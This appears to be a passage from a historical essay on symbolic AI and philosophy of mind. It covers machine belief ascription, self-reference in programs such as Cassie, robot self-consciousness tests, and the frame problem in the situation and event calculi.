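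A Martian might also divide the room differently, treating all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. McCarthy and Hayes replied that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads. They also argued by counting that very few automata split neatly into two loosely connected parts, so an automaton that can be split this way is very unlikely to have a second such split. They concluded that the ordinary division of the world into people and things is almost certainly special.

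Philosophers who think that determinism rules out free will can object that cutting a line changes the system, since in the real system the first automaton had to send a 2. McCarthy and Hayes have a good answer for planning, because a program that hasn't yet worked out what it will do has to treat each possible output as open. To learn from mistakes, it also needs to consider imaginary cuts and form sentences such as "had I done that, I would have succeeded". Their definition gives a program what the student had and GPS lacked. It may not be enough for praise and blame, and McCarthy later wrote that judging actions morally would require further axioms, at least one of them moral rather than factual.

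### Beliefs for thermostats

A program that reasons about itself needs sentences about its own beliefs, and those sentences need truth conditions. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) treated this as a question of how to ascribe mental qualities to physical systems. He called it the converse of the reductionist question of how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones.

He considers it legitimate to say that a machine has a belief if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if the statement helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Suppose a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, refuses to run somebody's program. The engineer may have the full program listing but be unable to see the machine's current state. She can ask whether the system believes that the user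 has used up his quota or has just had his turn, and she can often check these guesses without knowing much about the code.

In his most famous example, McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs, "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heating was on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But it isn't obvious that the example passes his own test of legitimacy. If a person believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to fetch a jumper, complain, or wonder who left the window open. The thermostat can only signal to the furnace, so saying that it has the same belief conveys much less.

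A breakdown in McCarthy's own house is a better example. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. The system could not detect the failure, and the plumber had to come twice. McCarthy concluded that a better system would know more about its own state of health.

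Words such as "tried" and "could have" seem to lose their meaning at the level of physics. To define them, McCarthy proposed that some concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory. Suppose a theory describes part of the world by three quantities, x, y and z, all currently equal to 1, and a fourth, u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Within the theory, u is definitely 3 but would be 5 if x were 2, because the theory treats x, y and z as separately adjustable, so "if x were 2" means changing x and leaving y and z alone. In the world itself, somebody might object that if x were 2, y would have been 3 as well.

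Two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees can agree on the answer after watching a film of the fall. They can do this because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine a whole alternative universe. McCarthy applied the idea to free will. In a theory where agents do what they believe will further their goals, an action comes from a belief of the form "I should do X now". The action was free if changing this one belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have stopped it. Whether an action was free is then a technical question within the theory, though people can still argue about whether to accept the theory.

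McCarthy's other kind of definition deals with belief itself. For a single machine, an engineer can write down a predicate B(s, p), meaning that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. For the thermostat, this would be a short list. McCarthy thought it impossible to give one such predicate that works for every machine, so he proposed a *second-order* definition, in which β(W, M, B) means that B is a good way of ascribing beliefs to machine M in world W. Under a good B, the machine's beliefs are fairly consistent, change for sensible reasons such as new observations, and explain its behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. B should also be economical, which rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone.

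McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to a machine to breaking a code. A solver can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but unless the message is very short, two different solutions almost never both produce sensible text. A thermostat is like a very short message because its behavior is simple enough to fit more than one interpretation. McCarthy said it wasn't clear whether to give it three beliefs about comfort, or one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

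McCarthy guessed that many philosophical arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics show only that those concepts need second-order definitions. He called his paper materialist in spirit, but noted that its logic would also permit souls, which one could model as extra automata. A person can therefore use his formal account of belief without accepting that a belief is only a state of a machine.

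McCarthy distinguished several kinds of self-consciousness. In the most primitive, a system constantly observes or controls certain quantities, such as the positions of its joints. The next kind requires a term "I" for an object that has a location like other objects. Further kinds require the system to treat "I" as one actor among others, and then to apply words such as "believes", "wants" and "can" to it. McCarthy said little about how "I" should differ from the system's other terms.

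### The shopper with the torn sack

The philosopher John Perry showed how much that difference matters in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), published the same year. He described how he once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker on each circuit. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

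Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and then he came to believe "I am making a mess". The word "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it or on when or where, like "now" and "here". Perry argued that no other expression can replace it in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the indexical. The same problem arises if he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, because he would still have to believe "I am that philosopher". He might also have forgotten that he had shaved, and then the description would not fit him, but "I am making a mess" would still be true.

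Knowing that the belief is about Perry, under whatever description, doesn't explain how he acts. He might have seen the messy shopper in a mirror, pointed and truly said "he is making a mess" without realizing that he was the shopper. His belief would have been about Perry, but he would have sped up to catch the man.

Perry solved this by separating what a person believes from the state in which he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and we can expect them all to look in their own carts. But their beliefs differ, because each is about a different person. Another shopper can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

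The Advice Taker's airport example left open how a program's sentences about itself come to guide its actions. Robot 7's program may contain the sentence "robot 7 is blocking the door" and still do nothing about it. Adding "I am robot 7" helps only if sentences containing "I" affect the program's movements in a way that sentences about other robots don't.

### Cassie's node for itself

Stuart Shapiro, William Rapaport and their colleagues at the State University of New York at Buffalo built this connection into a program called Cassie. Its beliefs form a network of terms, or nodes, each standing for something the program can reason about. The node B5, for instance, stands for a man named Bill, because the network contains Person(B5) and Propername(B5, "Bill"). The node for Cassie is B1. Between 1994 and 1997, in a project for NASA, the group connected the program to a wheeled robot with cameras.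 A blue cube stood for Bill, a yellow cube for a supervisor called Stu, and coloured balls for other robots. *Embodied Cassie* (Shapiro 1998) explains how B1 differs from the other nodes.

The program identifies Cassie's node through a variable outside the network, *I, whose value is B1, rather than through the label. When Cassie has to do something, the part of the program that carries out actions looks up *I and checks the network for information about actions by that node. For example, the agent must be looking at an object before going to it, and must find the object before looking at it.

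Suppose Stu types a request to find the green robot, whose node is B6. The program looks up a pair of codes for its colour and shape, and the cameras turn until they point at something that matches. The procedure for finding things then adds a sentence to the network, Occurs(Act(B1, find(B6)), B13), which records that Cassie found the green robot at the time B13. Because the procedure that performs the act also creates the belief about it, Cassie doesn't have to watch a robot move and infer which one it was. Shapiro compared this with the way a person knows that she is sitting down without having to work it out, as somebody else might.

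The program also uses this variable to handle pronouns. When Stu types "you", the program interprets it as the node in *I, and it interprets "I" as the node in a second variable, *YOU. In its own replies, "I" refers to the node in *I and "you" to the node in *YOU. If Stu asks "Who am I?", Cassie answers that he is a person named Stu. If he then tells Cassie to talk to Bill, the value of *YOU changes, and the same question gets the answer "Bill". The nodes B1 and B5 still represent Cassie and Bill.

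Perry's mirror example shows what B1 adds. Suppose the cameras picked up Cassie's reflection and the program made a new node for "the robot in the mirror". The program could collect any number of facts about that robot without connecting them to Cassie's own actions. Those facts would begin to affect what Cassie should do once the program inferred that the new node and B1 stood for the same robot.

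Other people's beliefs about themselves need separate treatment. In *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports* (1997), Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe used the example of Columbus, who believed that the land he saw before him was India. Columbus would have said "the land that *I* see before *me*", so the "he" in the report stands for his "I". Following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, they wrote such a pronoun as he*. It causes trouble for the rule that whatever somebody knows is true. "John knows that Paris is in France" implies that Paris is in France, but applying the same rule to "John knows that he* is rich" gives "he* is rich", where nothing links he* to John. Rapaport and colleagues argued that the difficulty comes from English, and they gave a single rule for Cassie's network that covers both cases.

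Philosophers still disagree about whether an inner "I" is an indexical. The spoken word refers to whoever says it, while B1 always refers to Cassie. Haythem Ismail, writing about agents of this kind in *Now*, concluded that the "I" in an agent's language of thought isn't indexical, and that only "now" is. Ruth Millikan had argued in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that action does not generally depend on the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to. On her view an agent needs an inner name for itself that is connected in a special way with its ability to act, and B1 fits that description well.

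Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They pointed out that swapping one name for another can spoil an explanation even without an indexical, since someone may run to meet Superman but ignore Clark Kent. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* extends Perry's reply to others who deny that indexicals are essential, and Perry still held in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some are, at least in the sense he originally meant. For a programmer, the dispute matters less than it seems, because Perry and Millikan both allow that thoughts about oneself have a special connection with action. In Cassie, a pointer to one node supplies a simple version of that connection. The pointer's name, *I, is not evidence of anything more, and critics within AI had long complained about programmers who named data structures after mental faculties.

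### Three robots and a pill

In 2015, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State gave a small humanoid robot a puzzle that it could solve only by recognising something about itself. They adapted the puzzle from a series of games that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed ten years earlier to tell conscious agents from others. Their paper is titled *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*.

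An experimenter told three robots that two of them had received a "dumbing pill", which would stop them from speaking, and that the third had received a harmless one. In fact, he had silenced two of them by pressing a button. He then asked them which pill they had received. None had enough information to answer, so all three tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. After hearing its own voice, that robot apologised and said it now knew, and could prove, that it had not received a dumbing pill.

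The reasoning takes three steps:

1. A robot that has received the dumbing pill cannot speak.
2. I have just spoken.
3. Therefore I have not received the dumbing pill.

The second step is the difficult one. The robot could learn nothing about its own pill from "A robot has just spoken", just as Perry learned nothing about his own cart from "a shopper is making a mess". Knowing that it had tried to speak was not enough either, since the silenced robots had also tried. A program that recorded each of its acts by carrying out the procedure, as Cassie did, might have wrongly concluded that it had spoken when its loudspeaker was off. The stuck valve in McCarthy's house was the same sort of failure. The robot in the test needed evidence from outside, and it had to connect that evidence with its symbol for itself.

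The demonstration shows that a machine can solve the puzzle in a real room with real sound. It shows very little about how widely the ability extends, because the researchers had chosen the puzzle in advance and supplied the rules about pills and a logic with a special symbol for the reasoner. A person who can solve this puzzle can usually also notice that she has left her keys at home or is boring her guests. Bringsjord did not claim that the robot had any experience of itself. He doubted that machines could, and aimed instead to build machines that pass the tests people pass.

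### Nobody in charge

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that no single part of a person's mind does the thinking. He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, and that none of them is intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates Add, which adds one block by activating Find, Get and Put. Cassie, by contrast, has one node for itself, which may suggest that a single part of the program does the thinking.

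The agents also compete. Builder may conflict with Wrecker, which knocks towers down, and both work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky suggested that the longer an agent's subordinates remain in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its rivals. If Builder and Wrecker cannot settle their conflict, Play weakens, Eat takes over, and the child wanders off to find food without any central self having weighed the choices. Minsky still thought the idea of a self was useful, partly because it keeps people from changing their aims too quickly.

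An inner self would explain very little, because its own decisions would need explaining, as would the thoughts of the inner reasoner in Haugeland's account. Minsky's agents avoid this regress because each is simpler than the mind it helps make up.

Twenty years later Minsky applied the same idea to self-models. *The Self* (Minsky 2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, gives each person many self-models, where in 1965 he had proposed a single M* in two parts. When a car won't start, a driver thinks of it as a set of mechanical parts if the key is stuck, as an electrical circuit if there is no spark, and as a system for burning fuel if the tank may be empty. Minsky's imaginary Joan likewise has separate models of herself as a business partner, as a family member, and as somebody with a pain in her knee. A single model that covered everything would be too complicated to use.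 If she asks whether she is the same person as she was ten years ago, the answer will be yes on some of her models and no on others, and Minsky advised asking which model suits the purpose.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and it had better be him. Minsky quotes this, and his theory implies that Fodor's wish is natural but mistaken. Minsky must still explain what switches Joan from one model to another at roughly the right moment. He answers that other agents do it, none of which sees the whole. That is possible, but the theory remains a sketch because neither book reports a working program in which such a society of agents runs a whole life.

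Daniel Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity in his 1992 essay "The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity". A chair's centre of gravity isn't one of its atoms, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart, but it is useful for predicting whether the chair will tip over. Dennett thought the self is a similar abstraction, the main character in the story that a person's words and actions form. Minsky quotes his description of people as "virtuoso novelists" who try to make their behaviour cohere into one good autobiography.

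To show that the story needs no author who understands it, Dennett imagined a machine that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". Gilbert is a fictional character, and the machine has no knowledge of him. He then imagined the machine on wheels, with whatever happens to it also happening to Gilbert in the novel. If someone locks the machine in a cupboard, it prints a plea for help, and the obvious interpretation is that Gilbert wants to get out. Dennett argued that nothing in the machine has to be Gilbert for this to work.

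Neither theory conflicts with Cassie's single node. The program uses B1 to keep together what it has recorded about one robot, not to control anything, and a society of agents could share such a node without any of them being in charge. If a self is a pattern in this sense, it also seems possible to copy it, an idea that writers on machine intelligence later took up. But Dennett's centre of gravity belongs to a description that somebody finds useful, while B1 is an item in a computer's memory that an engineer could locate and delete.

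### Models and experience

A common objection to all these accounts is that a model of a self is not a subject of experience. Thomas Nagel wrote in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. Cassie's network may contain a sentence recording that Cassie is looking at a green robot, but according to this objection, there may be nothing it is like to be Cassie looking at it, and adding a model of the model would only add more sentences to the network.

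Functionalists reply that this requires something beyond what mental states do. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam and others proposed that a state is pain because of its role, which is to be caused by damage and to cause distress, avoidance and the belief that one is in pain. If some state of a machine played that whole role, the machine would be in pain, and there would be no further fact to find. The machine would also insist, as people do, that its pain was more than a role. Minsky's theory of 1965 predicts this, since he expected a machine with a self-model like ours to be as stubborn about consciousness as we are.

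Opponents answer that explaining why people *say* they have experiences doesn't explain the experiences. David Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that one can coherently imagine a creature physically identical to a person, with the same models and convictions, but with no experiences. Functionalists either deny that this is coherent or deny that what people can imagine shows what is possible. The two sides disagree about whether a theory must explain the feeling of pain itself or only why people are so sure of it. The programs don't settle this, because both sides expect the same behaviour from a machine that reproduces the whole functional role.

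None of the programs came near to playing the functional role of an experience. The wheeled robot's program represented green as the code number 11, which it passed to the vision system so that the cameras would turn towards the right ball. Green could not remind Cassie of grass, and Cassie could not find one green more restful than another or grow tired of looking at it. A functionalist therefore has no more reason than Nagel to think that Cassie had experiences.

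## The past as a sequence of actions, 1963 to 1997

When the program Cassie found the green robot, it stored a sentence recording the act and its time. Such sentences record what happened but not how things stood afterwards. To work that out, a program also needs information about what each act changed and what it left alone. John McCarthy took up this problem in 1963 because his proposed Advice Taker had to predict the results of actions before choosing one, so symbolic AI's account of the past grew out of a theory of planning.

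### Situations and fluents

In *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (1963), McCarthy defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at some instant. He compared it to a point in the physicist's phase space, from which the laws of motion determine everything that follows. Nobody could write down a complete situation, so a program would store only some facts about it, such as raining(s), which means "it is raining in situation s". McCarthy used *fluent* for anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining, the time or a person's location. He took the word from Newton, who had used it for quantities that vary with time.

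In the main example of *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, a monkey wants bananas that hang out of reach, and a box stands in the corner. McCarthy derived from seven premises that the monkey can get the bananas by moving the box under them and climbing onto it. One premise states both that climbing onto a box puts the climber on top and that the box stays where it was. Without the second part, the proof would fail, since the box might have moved.

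McCarthy's theory dealt only with the future, and he noted at the end that someone should extend it to the past. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes added operators for "at some time in the past" and "at all times in the past". More importantly, they added an expression for the situation that results when a person does action a in situation s, which later writers usually shorten to do(a, s). This notation, with its fluents and axioms, is the situation calculus.

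### A block, a move and a coat of paint

Suppose that blocks A and B are on a table and A is blue. A robot puts A on B and then paints A red. With S0 as the starting situation, the next two are:

- S1 = do(move(A, B), S0)
- S2 = do(paint(A, Red), S1)

Before the robot can move one block onto another, both must have clear tops. That is a precondition. The programmer also supplies the effects of the two actions:

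- on(x, y, do(move(x, y), s)), or in words, after the robot moves x onto y, x is on y
- colour(x, do(paint(x, c), s)) = c, or in words, after the robot paints x with colour c, x has that colour

A program can now prove that A is on B in S1 and that A is red in S2. It can't prove that A is still on B in S2, because the rules do not exclude the possibility that painting a block knocks it off. Nor can it prove that A was still blue in S1. The programmer has to add statements of what does not change, called frame axioms. One of them is

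on(x, y, s) → on(x, y, do(paint(z, c), s)),

which means that if x is on y, it is still there after the robot paints anything any colour.

### Counting what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes noticed the difficulty while formalising a telephone call. They wanted to prove that if someone with a telephone and a directory looks up a friend's number and dials it, the two will end up talking. The proof failed because no premise stated that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes added these premises by hand and admitted that the repair was ad hoc.

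They calculated that a programmer might have to write mn such statements for n actions and m fluents, or 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 fluents. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025), a lecture that draws on Ray Reiter's teaching slides, gives twice as many, 20,000, because a fluent that can be true or false needs one statement for staying true and another for staying false. This is an upper limit, since every useful action changes something, but most actions leave most things unchanged. A 51st action could require another 400 statements. The frame problem, in its original technical sense, is how to avoid writing all these statements and still draw the right conclusions.

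People seem to manage with a single default assumption, that an action leaves a thing unchanged unless they have evidence to the contrary. This is known as the common sense law of inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains why classical logic has trouble expressing it. In classical logic, new premises never invalidate an earlier conclusion. But someone who concludes that a block will keep its colour has to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the block is in the rain and its paint is still wet.

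### The gun that unloaded itself

During the 1980s many researchers therefore turned to non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses only the interpretations of the premises in which certain predicates are true of as few things as possible. This seemed easy to apply to inertia by treating every change as an abnormality and allowing no more abnormalities than the premises require.

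Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed in 1987 that this fails on a very short story. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a moment and then shoots at a victim. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun kills. In the version that Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, uses, a sneeze takes the place of the wait. Anyone who hears the story concludes that the victim dies, but the premises allow two courses of events:

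| | Load | Sneeze | Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | the gun becomes loaded | nothing changes | the victim dies |
| Unintended | the gun becomes loaded | the gun becomes unloaded | nothing changes |

Each course of events contains one change that the other lacks, so neither set of changes is a subset of the other, and both are minimal under circumscription. Only what is true in both follows, so the victim's death can't be derived. In the unintended course, an unexplained change in the middle of the story prevents a well-explained one at the end.

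Yoav Shoham and others proposed preferring courses of events in which changes come as late as possible. This gives the right answer about the gun, since the death comes later than the unloading. The rule works for prediction, but it can go badly wrong when someone uses it to reconstruct the past. If a man parks his car on Monday and finds it gone on Wednesday, the rule implies that it vanished just before he looked, when he should conclude only that it went some time in those two days.

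A better remedy, which Vladimir Lifschitz adopted, was to minimise what actions can cause instead of the changes themselves. *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) has an appendix on his causality axioms for the shooting problem. If the premises don't imply that sneezing can unload a gun, then in the minimal theory it can't, however many later changes result.

### One axiom for each fluent

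Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a way to get the same result in ordinary classical logic. He combined everything that can affect a fluent F into one successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

The double arrow means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The expression γ⁺ covers every case where an action makes F true, and γ⁻ covers every case where an action makes it false. So F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

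For the blocks, the axiom is that x is on y after an action exactly when the action was moving x onto y, or x was already on y and the action did not move x somewhere else. A program can now prove that A is still on B in S2, because A was on B in S1 and painting A does not move it. Because the axiom applies to any action a, it can replace many separate axioms, including those for painting a block, opening a door and, in one of Soutchanski's examples, electing a new prime minister. Under a similar axiom, the gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was neither unloading nor firing it, so a loaded gun is still loaded after someone sneezes.

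With 200 fluents and 50 actions, a programmer needs 200 of these axioms and 50 more for the preconditions, 250 in all instead of 20,000. This count excludes the 1,225 statements, one for each pair of actions, that different names stand for different actions, but a computer can easily produce those. Reiter had forerunners, including Andrew Haas. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* gives an axiom of the kind Haas proposed in 1987. Under this axiom, a robot that was holding an object and no longer holds it must have put it down.

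The saving depends mainly on the assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are complete. If the programmer forgets that an earthquake can topple a block, the program will prove that the block stays put. Actions must also happen one at a time, have definite results and take no time. If moving a tray also moves the cup on it, the programmer has to include that side effect in the axiom for the cup's location. Reiter's full title qualifies "simple solution" with "(sometimes)". His colleagues in Toronto later extended the method to simultaneous actions, time and continuous processes.

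Preconditions have a similar weakness. McCarthy and Hayes listed things that could spoil their telephone call, such as a torn-out page or a misprint in the directory, a blind caller, or a fault on the line, and observed that one can always think of more. This is the qualification problem. Reiter's method, as Soutchanski presents it, ignores the minor exceptions and treats the preconditions the programmer has written down as the only ones. That is reasonable for a robot in a tidy room, but it does not solve the qualification problem.

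Even a short list of axioms can take a long time to use. Thielscher (1999) argued in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor state axioms solve the representational part of the frame problem but not the inferential part, which concerns computing what persists. For example, a program that updates 200 fluents by applying each one's axiom after each of ten actions has to apply axioms 2,000 times, mostly to find that nothing has changed. Thielscher's alternative, the fluent calculus, updates the state description as a whole by removing what an action makes false and adding what it makes true.

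### "It's a history"

Reiter's work changed the meaning of "situation", the central term of the situation calculus. In *Position Statement for NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, Sandewall (1997) asked colleagues to state exactly what their formalisms assumed about the world. Reiter answered that many people still did not understand what a situation was. He wrote that it is a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history."

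McCarthy's and Reiter's definitions of a situation give different results when two sequences of actions produce the same state. Suppose one robot paints a white block red and then blue, while another paints an identical block blue straight away. If nothing else differs, the robots end in the same situation in McCarthy's sense, but in different situations in Reiter's, because their sequences of actions differ. Reiter's axioms make the situations into a tree that starts at S0 and branches at every possible action, and its branches never rejoin.

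Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the 1969 paper, protested in the debate that Sandewall edited. He compared McCarthy's definition with Reiter's and concluded that the two men were talking about different things. He saw nothing wrong with inventing a new formalism, but he thought it misleading to keep the old name, and suggested "gofsitcalc", a joke on GOFAI, for the original. When *Foundations for the Situation Calculus*, by Levesque, Pirri and Reiter, later presented the Toronto system, McCarthy complained that it was only one formalism among several. Reiter agreed that "Foundations for a Calculus of Situations" might be a better title and asked the editor to change it.

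Graham White, a mathematician, wondered in the same exchange whether the dispute was only about notation, as when mathematicians build the natural numbers out of sets in two equivalent ways. Hayes replied that a state of the world and a sequence of actions are different kinds of thing, as a position differs from a velocity. Reiter's axioms support Hayes because they prevent branches from rejoining, while McCarthy's definition allows it. But the two notions are easy to connect. Mikhail Soutchanski had already suggested in the 1997 debate that a snapshot is what all of Reiter's histories that leave the world in the same state have in common.

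Keeping the sequence helps when a robot's action fails, because the robot can search its past actions for the cause. It also lets a planner that proves a suitable situation exists read the plan off that situation's name. Hayes objected that the old calculus described a world in which only the robot moves. Reiter answered that the sequence can also include other agents' actions, such as the dog Fido eating the sandwich the robot was sent to fetch.

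Reiter also claimed that a suitable solution to the frame problem lets one reason in every direction, including from the present to the past. Hayes did not see how the calculus could infer that somebody had shot Drew McDermott from his being healthy in one situation and dead of a gunshot in a later one. Reiter was right about the logic. If McDermott was alive at the start of a sequence of actions and dead at the end, some action in it must have killed him, and if the axiom for "alive" lists shooting as the only cause of death, that action must have been a shooting. The inference therefore depends on the axiom listing every action that could have killed him.

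Reiter's tree of histories contains every sequence of actions that can be written down, including sequences that no robot could carry out because a precondition fails along the way. Most of these histories never happened, so using the tree to reason about the past requires specifying which branch is the actual one.

### Pieces of space-time and dated events

Hayes had used the word "history" for something else since the late 1970s, when he tried to formalise everyday knowledge of physical things. He defined a history as a bounded piece of space-time, such as the flight of a ball from the hand to the wall, or the life of a puddle from the spill until it dries. A state of the whole world is then a history that is very wide and has no duration. Two histories that are far enough apart do not affect each other, so a theory of the puddle need not mention events in the next town.

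Hayes claimed that the frame problem does not arise for such histories, since they involve no situations or actions. Murray Shanahan disagreed, and other critics had asked what stops a ball's history from ending in the middle of the table. Hayes answered that a description of a history includes its boundaries, and that without friction a rolling ball's history can end only in an impact, which requires something to hit. This answers their question, but a program that predicts where the ball will be in two seconds still has to rule out obstacles in its path, which requires an assumption of completeness much like Reiter's.

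Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986, partly for databases that have to keep track of events. It replaces the chain of situations with a timeline. The programmer states when events happen and which fluents, or conditions that can change, each kind of event starts or stops. In Shanahan's simplest version, a fluent holds at a given time if it held at the beginning or an earlier event started it, and no event has stopped it since. If eating makes a person happy and she eats at noon, she is happy at five past unless something upset her in between.

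The event calculus suits stories with gaps. Its user can write that a fire broke out in 1850 and that somebody rebuilt the house in 1870 without listing what happened in between. Kowalski and Sadri point out in *The Situation Calculus and Event Calculus Compared* (1994) that in the standard situation calculus, the name of a situation lists every action since the start, which makes it almost impossible to represent a narrative that is only partly known. The situation calculus is better suited to actions that someone might take. Kowalski and Sadri also proved that, with some modifications and restrictions, each calculus implies the other (the situation calculus needs an additional principle of induction), so the choice is often a matter of convenience.

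Shanahan avoids the shooting problem by minimising two lists separately, one of the effects of actions and one of the events that occur. The effects list includes the rule that shooting kills if the gun is loaded, and it has no entry for sneezing. The program settles this list independently of how the story ends, so it can't rule out the death by assuming that the gun was unloaded for no reason. It then combines the lists and concludes that the victim dies.

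A variant called the Russian turkey shoot tests for the opposite error. Somebody spins the gun's chamber between loading and shooting, so a good theory should imply neither that the turkey dies nor that it survives. Shanahan gets this result by exempting the fluent "loaded" from inertia after the spin. He admits that the exemption is too permissive, since the axioms then allow the gun to switch between loaded and unloaded many times before the shot.

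### The philosophers' frame problem

By 1997 Hayes was complaining that "frame problem" had come to mean almost anything, from Hume's problem of induction to the cost of computer memory. Philosophers had mostly used it for a question about relevance. In his essay "Cognitive Wheels" (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this but fails to see that it matters. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is also destroyed, while still listing the thousands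 of consequences it has decided to ignore.

Successor state axioms help the second robot a good deal, because it no longer needs a separate premise about the walls for every action. They also help the first robot, if its programmer has written that things on a wagon move with the wagon. They don't help the third robot choose which of its many facts to think about before the bomb explodes.

Jerry Fodor attacked the idea that most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" if it exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he turns the refrigerator on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so one small action changes a huge number of facts. Fodor's point is that logic alone doesn't rule out putting "is a fridgeon" in a robot's database, though nobody would do so. The law of inertia works only if the fluents are sensible, and in the programs, people chose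 them.

Researchers in AI can fairly reply that they never promised to derive good sense from logic, and that Reiter answered the question McCarthy and Hayes had asked. By the late 1990s logicians could state briefly what actions leave unchanged and draw the right conclusions, at least where actions are well defined and their effects known, and they had extended this to many harder cases. Nobody had an equally general account of how a system with a large store of facts finds the few that are relevant to its current task, the question Hubert Dreyfus had been pressing since the 1960s.

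### Caesar at the river

A history in Reiter's sense lists actions in order. With the axioms and a description of the starting situation, it also determines whether each action was possible and what it changed. The event calculus adds dates and allows gaps. A historian needs all of this, and formal methods can help check, for example, whether a messenger could have reached Rome in time.

Suppose a programmer formalises Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon in 49 BC. The precondition of cross(Caesar, Rubicon) is that Caesar is on the north bank, and the effect is that he is on the south bank. Roman law forbade him to bring his army into Italy, so the crossing was also an act of rebellion, which the programmer can add as another effect. A historian has to find out that the law mattered and the depth of the water did not, whereas in the formal version someone has decided this before the program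 starts.

The historian also has to establish what happened. Caesar's account of the war does not mention the Rubicon, while Suetonius, writing more than a century and a half later, describes the crossing in detail. The calculi either take the list of events as given or search for a list that would explain a known outcome, and several lists may fit. Hayes counted about five ways a pool of liquid could have got onto a table that was dry earlier. Choosing between them takes evidence about leaks and spills. A historian choosing between Caesar and Suetonius likewise needs evidence about how each came to write what he did.

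Some descriptions of the past also depend on what came later. Nobody watching Caesar cross the Rubicon could have known that he was starting the war that ended the Republic. The philosopher Arthur Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences, and argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that historical writing is full of them. Reiter's calculus can express them because it can relate an earlier situation to a later one on the same branch. But its axioms give no reason to connect the crossing with the end of the Republic rather than with any of the thousands of other events that followed.

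The branching tree seems to offer historians a way to study what might have happened instead. McCarthy and Hayes were cautious even about that. They imagined asking a man how he would feel if he had challenged somebody to a duel. He might answer that it depends on whether the words had popped out of his mouth inexplicably or somebody had given him a drug that made him belligerent. They concluded that an action nobody will actually take has a definite result only within a simplified description of the world. If Caesar had sent his army home instead, what happened next would have depended partly on his reasons, which do(disband(Caesar), s) does not include.

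## Human lives and scientific discoveries as programs, 1965 to 1990

A program that included Caesar's reasons for crossing the Rubicon would need a description of what he believed and wanted. Robert Abelson, a social psychologist at Yale, had been working on such descriptions of his own contemporaries since the late 1950s. In 1965, he and J. Douglas Carroll published an "ideology machine" consisting of a set of beliefs and operations on them (Wardrip-Fruin 2008, *EP 4.3*). The sample beliefs included a common Cold War view ("Russia controls Cuba's subversion of Latin America"), a plain fact ("Stevenson ran for President") and an absurdity ("Barry Goldwater believes in socialism").

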